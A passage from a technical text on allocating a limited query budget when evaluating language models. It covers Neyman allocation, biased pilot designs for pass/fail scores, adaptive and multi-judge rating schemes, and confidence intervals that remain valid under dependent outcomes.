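The proof also covers the simplest form of call dependence, in which every two calls on the same prompt have correlation r. Only the values in T and the noise variances change, so the four steps stay the same. The evaluator still has to estimate r separately, because the pilot for ρ can't separate r from the prompt effect, and a wrong value of r can produce the wrong weights.

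The proof can fail when the correlation depends on the timing of the calls. Suppose answers in the same session are identical and answers in different sessions are independent. One query in each of two sessions gives an average with variance σ²/2. A third query in the first session raises the variance to 5σ²/9, because the average counts the first session twice. The extra query therefore lowers the precision, which step 1 rules out. A session that raises or lowers the scores on many prompts together causes another problem, since the covariance matrix then depends on which prompts share a session.

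An evaluator can avoid the first problem by sending calls in blocks of equal size. If every block contains R calls on one prompt and runs in its own session, the average for that prompt has noise variance

σ_i²[1 + (R − 1)r]/n_i

This is again a constant divided by n_i, so the proof applies. The evaluator now rounds the number of blocks instead of queries. With B/R blocks for l prompts, efficient rounding loses at most lR/B of the information. For 20 prompts and 1,000 queries, the maximum loss is 2% with single calls and 10% with blocks of five.

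## Allocating when the variances are unknown

Neyman allocation needs the noise standard deviation σ_i of every prompt, which an evaluator rarely knows in advance. The evaluator can spend some of the budget estimating these values, but with pass/fail scores this can make the final score much less accurate than dividing the queries equally.

### The two-step procedure

Jo and Wilson propose a two-step version of Neyman allocation for language models:

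1. Query each of the K prompts m₀ times and compute the sample standard deviation σ̂_i of the scores.
2. Divide the remaining B − Km₀ queries in proportion to σ̂_i, rounding down.

The final score uses the answers from both steps. In their setting each query rewords the question, so σ_i includes the effect of wording as well as sampling noise. For benchmarks too large for the budget, they recommend few queries per question, but at least three so that the variance estimate is good enough.

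Three pilot answers per prompt are too few to estimate the variance of pass/fail scores. If a model passes a prompt with probability q = 0.9, all three answers agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. The estimated variance is then zero, and the prompt gets no more queries.

This also biases the score. When the pilot answers are all passes, the estimate stays at 1 forever. When they are mixed, the prompt gets more queries, and with enough of them its estimate approaches 0.9. The expected estimate therefore tends to

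0.729 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.972

For any q, the bias with three pilot answers tends to q(1 − q)(2q − 1). It is positive for prompts that the model usually passes and negative for those it usually fails, and it is largest at q = 0.79, where it reaches 9.6 points. The errors cancel on a benchmark with equally many easy and hard prompts, but they raise the score on a benchmark where the model does well.

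Suppose a model passes each of 100 prompts with probability 0.9 and the budget is 1,000 queries. A pilot uses 300 queries, three per prompt, and the other 700 are split among the prompts with mixed results, of which there are about 27. The expected score is then 96.5%, although the true pass rate is 90%. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.3 points because it treats the other 73 prompts as having no variance. Ten queries on each prompt would give an unbiased score with a standard error of 0.95 points.

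Lengthening the pilot only slowly reduces the chance that all its answers agree. At q = 0.9, that chance is 59% with five answers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

The procedure is much safer when scores follow a normal distribution. The sample mean and sample variance are then independent, so an allocation based on the variance doesn't favor high or low means. Pass/fail scores lack this independence because their mean determines their variance.

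*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) traces the warning about small pilots back to a 1935 paper. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, studies experiments that compare a treatment with a control and use a pilot only to plan the main wave. A group with zero pilot variance then gets no observations in the main wave, which leaves no data for estimating its mean. Yamin proves that for any finite pilot size, the worst-case variance of the two-step rule is infinite. In simulations based on four field experiments, a pilot of 30 observations made the average loss infinite in six of nine cases. Equal or proportional division never lost more than 5.6% compared with the ideal allocation.

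### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is a minimum number of queries per prompt. If every prompt gets at least twice as many queries as in the pilot, the limiting bias halves, from 7.2 to 3.6 points at q = 0.9. A minimum high enough to remove most of the bias leaves few queries to reallocate. Yamin objects similarly to a fixed minimum share, because a large share keeps the allocation far from the best one even after a long pilot, while a small share gives little protection.

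Another remedy is to smooth the variances by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each prompt's pilot results. Three passes out of three then count as four out of five, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.40. Two out of three count as three out of five, which gives 0.49. No prompt gets an estimate of zero, but the allocation is now close to equal, because three answers are too few to estimate the variance well.

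Yamin's own rule has the same effect. It computes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and, with two groups, applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints. The rule divides the observations equally when the pilot is uninformative and moves toward Neyman allocation as the intervals narrow. In the simulations, its average loss was at most 0.09 percentage points higher than that of the equal or proportional division. For a prompt with three agreeing answers, a 95% interval for σ_i still runs from 0 to 0.5, the largest possible value.

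Smoothing reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, since the pilot still influences how many queries each prompt gets. Scoring only the second stage removes the bias, as long as every prompt gets at least one second-stage query. But discarding a pilot that used 30% of the budget raises the variance by about 43%.

The evaluator can avoid most of that loss by averaging the two stages with weights fixed in advance. If the pilot is 30% of the budget, each prompt's estimate is 0.3 times its pilot mean plus 0.7 times its second-stage mean. This estimate is unbiased because both means are unbiased and the weights don't depend on the results. It is slightly less precise than it could be on prompts that receive many more or many fewer queries than average.

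The table compares these options on 100 prompts. The model always passes 50 of them, passes 30 with probability 0.9 and passes 20 half the time. The numbers are the approximate root-mean-square error of the mean score, which combines bias and chance error, in percentage points:

| Method | 10 queries per prompt, pilot of 3 | 100 queries per prompt, pilot of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 0.88 | 0.28 |
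| Two-step, no protection | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Two-step, minimum of twice the pilot | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| Smoothed, all answers pooled | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Smoothed, second stage only | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| Smoothed, fixed weights | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Neyman allocation with known variances | 0.62 | 0.19 |

With ten queries per prompt, no version is noticeably better than equal allocation, and the unprotected procedure is far worse. With 100 queries per prompt, smoothing and fixed weights achieve about a third of the possible reduction in error. An evaluator with a small budget and no earlier data on the prompts therefore cannot achieve the large gains that Shen and colleagues calculated from known success probabilities.

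### Adaptive allocation for an AI judge

An evaluator can update the allocation after every query instead of fixing it after one pilot. Saha and colleagues do this with an AI judge that rates K prompt-response pairs, and they aim to minimize the expected largest error among the K average ratings.

With known variances, sending each query to the pair with the largest σ_i²/n_i produces the worst-prompt rule. With unknown variances, the method first rates every pair t₀ times and then replaces σ_i² with an upper confidence bound:

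V̄_i = σ̂_i² / (1 − √(4 log(4KB/δ)/n_i))

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. The variance bound is well above σ̂_i² when a pair has few ratings and approaches it as ratings accumulate, so a low first estimate doesn't stop the sampling of a pair too early. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound on the largest error is proportional to √(Σσ_i²/B), as with known variances, apart from logarithmic factors.

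The proof assumes normally distributed noise, so the sample variance is never exactly zero. With pass/fail scores or whole-number ratings, the sample variance can be zero, and then the bound is also zero because it is a multiple of the sample variance. If a pair's first t₀ ratings are all the same, it therefore gets no more ratings while any other pair has a positive bound, as in the two-step procedure.

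To test the method, Saha and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people have rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each pair 30 times on each of four qualities. The simulated judge then drew at random from these stored ratings. With 50,000 queries, the adaptive method's largest error was 16% to 36% lower than equal allocation's across the eight combinations of model and quality. With 100,000 queries, it was 4% to 29% lower. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the errors were:

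| Queries | Equal | Adaptive | Known variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.263 |
| 100,000 | 0.291 | 0.220 | 0.187 |

According to the paper, the adaptive method reduces the number of queries by about half. That holds in four of the eight combinations, where it had a smaller error with 50,000 queries than equal allocation had with 100,000. In the other four, its error was larger.

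The result also depends on tuning. The experiments used a warm-up of about 20 ratings per pair and δ = 0.007, chosen because it worked well across all of them. With δ = 0.07, the warm-up was half as long, and after 50,000 queries the method was no better than equal allocation. The theorem requires t₀ = 16 log(4KB/δ), which is about 400 ratings per pair in this experiment, so the warm-up alone would take four times the larger budget. At budgets like these, the experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

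### Several judges

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. Judge j costs c_j per rating, and its ratings of pair i have variance σ_ij². When the variances are known, the best plan assigns each pair only to the judge with the smallest c_jσ_ij². For example, a judge with a price of 1 and a variance of 0.2 is better than one with a price of 4 and a variance of 0.1. A budget of 10 buys 10 ratings from the first judge, and their mean has variance 0.02. The same budget buys only 2.5 ratings from the second, for a variance of 0.04.

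The evaluator also chooses how to combine the errors on different pairs. Minimizing the sum of squared errors gives Neyman allocation when there is one judge, and minimizing the largest error gives the σ_i² rule, so both earlier rules are special cases.

When the variances are unknown, the method has two stages and scores only the second. It deals with zero variances by adding a constant to every estimated standard deviation:

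τ = R√(2 log(4KJ/δ)/(N₀ − 1))

where R is the range of the scores, J is the number of judges and N₀ is the number of pilot ratings that each judge gives each pair. (This τ is unrelated to the prompt effect.) Unlike a multiplier, an added constant works when all the pilot ratings agree. As the budget grows, the main term of the error bound matches the one for known variances.

The constant is very conservative at ordinary budgets. With pass/fail scores, 100 pairs, one judge, δ = 0.05 and 20 pilot ratings per pair, it is 0.97, almost twice the largest standard deviation a pass/fail score can have, so the resulting allocation is close to equal. Reducing the constant to 0.1 would take about 1,800 pilot ratings per pair. In the paper's experiments, a variant that omits the constant and assumes normally distributed scores did as well or better, although its guarantee doesn't cover bounded scores.

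### Persistent errors and correlated ratings

Both guarantees assume that repeated ratings of a pair are independent and average out to the true score. Lee and colleagues also assume that all judges give the same average rating for each pair. They note that at temperature 0 repeated ratings may be nearly identical, so a pilot provides little information about the variance.

Suppose instead that a judge misreads one response and rates it half a point too high every time. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of their average is 0.52 after 50 ratings and 0.51 after 100, and more ratings can't bring it below 0.5. The allocation method can't detect the half-point error, because it is the same in every rating and adds nothing to the sample variance. With several judges, the method may therefore choose a consistently wrong judge over a noisier one that is right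 on average.

Persistent errors are especially harmful when the goal is to minimize the largest error. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across 1,000 pairs, the largest is typically about 1 point, even though the error bound falls toward zero as the budget grows. An average over all the pairs is less affected because errors in opposite directions cancel, but a judge that is too generous everywhere still shifts it.

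Neither paper measures how large these errors are. In the HelpSteer2 experiments by Lee and colleagues, however, the error leveled off above zero as the budget grew. They suggest that the judges' average ratings may differ from the consensus scores used as the truth. They add that an evaluator can't recover the true score without further information about such a bias. Correcting the bias requires evidence from outside the judge, such as human ratings of a random sample of pairs.

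If calls on prompt i have correlation r_i, the sample variance estimates σ_i²(1 − r_i), as in the pilot for ρ. This is the right quantity for allocation because it is the only part of the variance that more queries reduce. For the mean score, allocating in proportion to the estimated standard deviations is therefore still correct on average, even if r_i differs between prompts. Scoring only the second stage also remains unbiased if every pair of calls on a prompt, across both stages, has the same kind of dependence.

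The reported precision is wrong, though. With 100 queries on a prompt that the model passes half the time and r_i = 0.05, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points, but the true standard error is 12.2 points.

### Intervals that allow dependent outcomes

Cheng and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by changing the target to the average outcome over a fixed grid of planned runs. The evaluator defines the grid by fixing the tasks, model version, settings and random seeds in advance. With 880 tasks and five runs each, the grid has 4,400 outcomes. The evaluator then observes a random selection of them. The interval relies only on the randomness of this selection, so a 95% interval contains the grid's average at least 95% of the time for any set of outcomes, including dependent ones.

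An evaluator who samples one run per task may get the exact average but can't tell from those runs that it is exact. In one possible grid, the model passes all five runs on about 40% of the tasks and fails all five on the rest. In another, it passes exactly two of the five runs on every task. One random run per task looks the same in both cases, with about 40% passes. If the evaluator sees 42%, the true average is 42% in the first grid and 40% in the second, so an interval that is valid for both has to include both values.

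Cheng and colleagues prove that this problem affects every valid interval based on one run per task. For 880 tasks and five planned runs, the average width must be at least about 1 percentage point on some grids where the estimate is exact. Their practical interval for this case is much wider, at about ±4.6 points.

Repeating some of the tasks narrows it. If the model passes a fraction p_i of the L planned runs on task i, two different runs disagree with probability

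2Lp_i(1 − p_i)/(L − 1)

A single randomly chosen run has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so the rate at which two runs of the same task disagree, measured on a random subset of tasks, shows how far off the average could be. With 1,100 outputs, the evaluator can run all 880 tasks once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. The simplest interval in the paper is then about ±1.0 point if none of the 220 pairs disagree and ±2.7 points if 22 do. Choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random would give about ±2.6 points for a model that passes half of them, so the repeats help only when disagreements are rare.

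They were rare in the main test, which used recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Across 16 model configurations, mostly from 2024, the median share of tasks with five identical outcomes was 89%. With 1,100 outputs, a refined version of the interval was narrower on average than the one from uniform random sampling in 15 of the 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

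Part of this advantage comes from covering every task, which uniform sampling doesn't do. To isolate the value of the repeats, Cheng and colleagues computed a second interval from the same outputs without using the number of disagreements. In the median configuration, the interval that used this number was less than half as wide as the one that didn't.

The method did poorly on other data. The refined interval was narrower than uniform sampling's in only 6 of 144 conditions on coding agents with up to two attempts per run, and in 27 of 528 conditions on runs of up to 1,000 responses. The intervals are also conservative. On LiveCodeBench, the nominal 95% intervals contained the grid's average at least 99% of the time.

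The guarantee covers only the planned runs. To draw a conclusion about the model's underlying success probabilities, the evaluator still has to assume that the runs are independent, and the paper's method then widens the interval by about 2 points on each side for 4,400 runs, with a further 5% chance of error. If all the planned runs take place on one bad day, the interval applies only to that day. Scheduling the five runs of each task on five different days makes the target an average over those days, and the random selection accounts for differences between them.

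### Splitting the budget between estimation and certification

If adding a prompt uses no budget beyond its queries, the best design for estimating performance on a wider pool of prompts queries each sampled prompt once. This design also gives a valid standard error, because the spread of scores across prompts includes both prompt effects and sampling noise.

The conflict arises when the evaluator also wants an interval for the fixed set of prompts. With the earlier variances of τ² = 0.179 and σ² = 0.061, querying 880 prompts once each gives a standard error of 1.65 points if the results are generalized to new prompts and 0.83 points if they cover only these 880. The evaluator can estimate only the first standard error from single answers, because separating σ² from τ² requires repeated answers to the same prompt.

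Querying some prompts twice raises the standard error fairly little. Suppose the evaluator has 1,100 queries and could use up to 1,100 prompts from the pool. Querying 1,100 prompts once each gives a standard error of 1.48 points for new prompts. Querying 880 prompts once and 220 of them again raises it to 1.63 points, but lets the evaluator measure the sampling noise directly.

Repeating about a quarter of the prompts is reasonable. On LiveCodeBench, the median width relative to uniform sampling was 1.56 with no repeats, 0.81 with 88 prompts repeated, 0.69 with 220 and 0.67 with 440, so most of the benefit came from the first 220.

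For a fixed list of prompts, a workable split depends on the average number of queries per prompt:

| Queries per prompt | How to use them |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | One on every prompt, then a second on randomly chosen prompts |
| 2 to a few dozen | The same number on every prompt |
| About 100 or more | A pilot of about 20 per prompt, then smoothed Neyman allocation with at least two second-stage queries on every prompt |

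The boundary between the last two rows is approximate and depends on how much the noise varies between prompts. An evaluator who already has results from a similar model can start adapting at a smaller budget.

In the first row, the evaluator has to choose the repeated prompts before seeing any results, because Cheng and colleagues prove coverage only for repeats chosen this way. Their guarantee would not apply if the evaluator sent the second queries to prompts that look noisy. In the last row, the evaluator can combine the stages with fixed weights and estimate each σ_i² from the second-stage answers alone. If the calls are independent, the pilot affects the number of these answers but not their values, so the variance estimates are unbiased.
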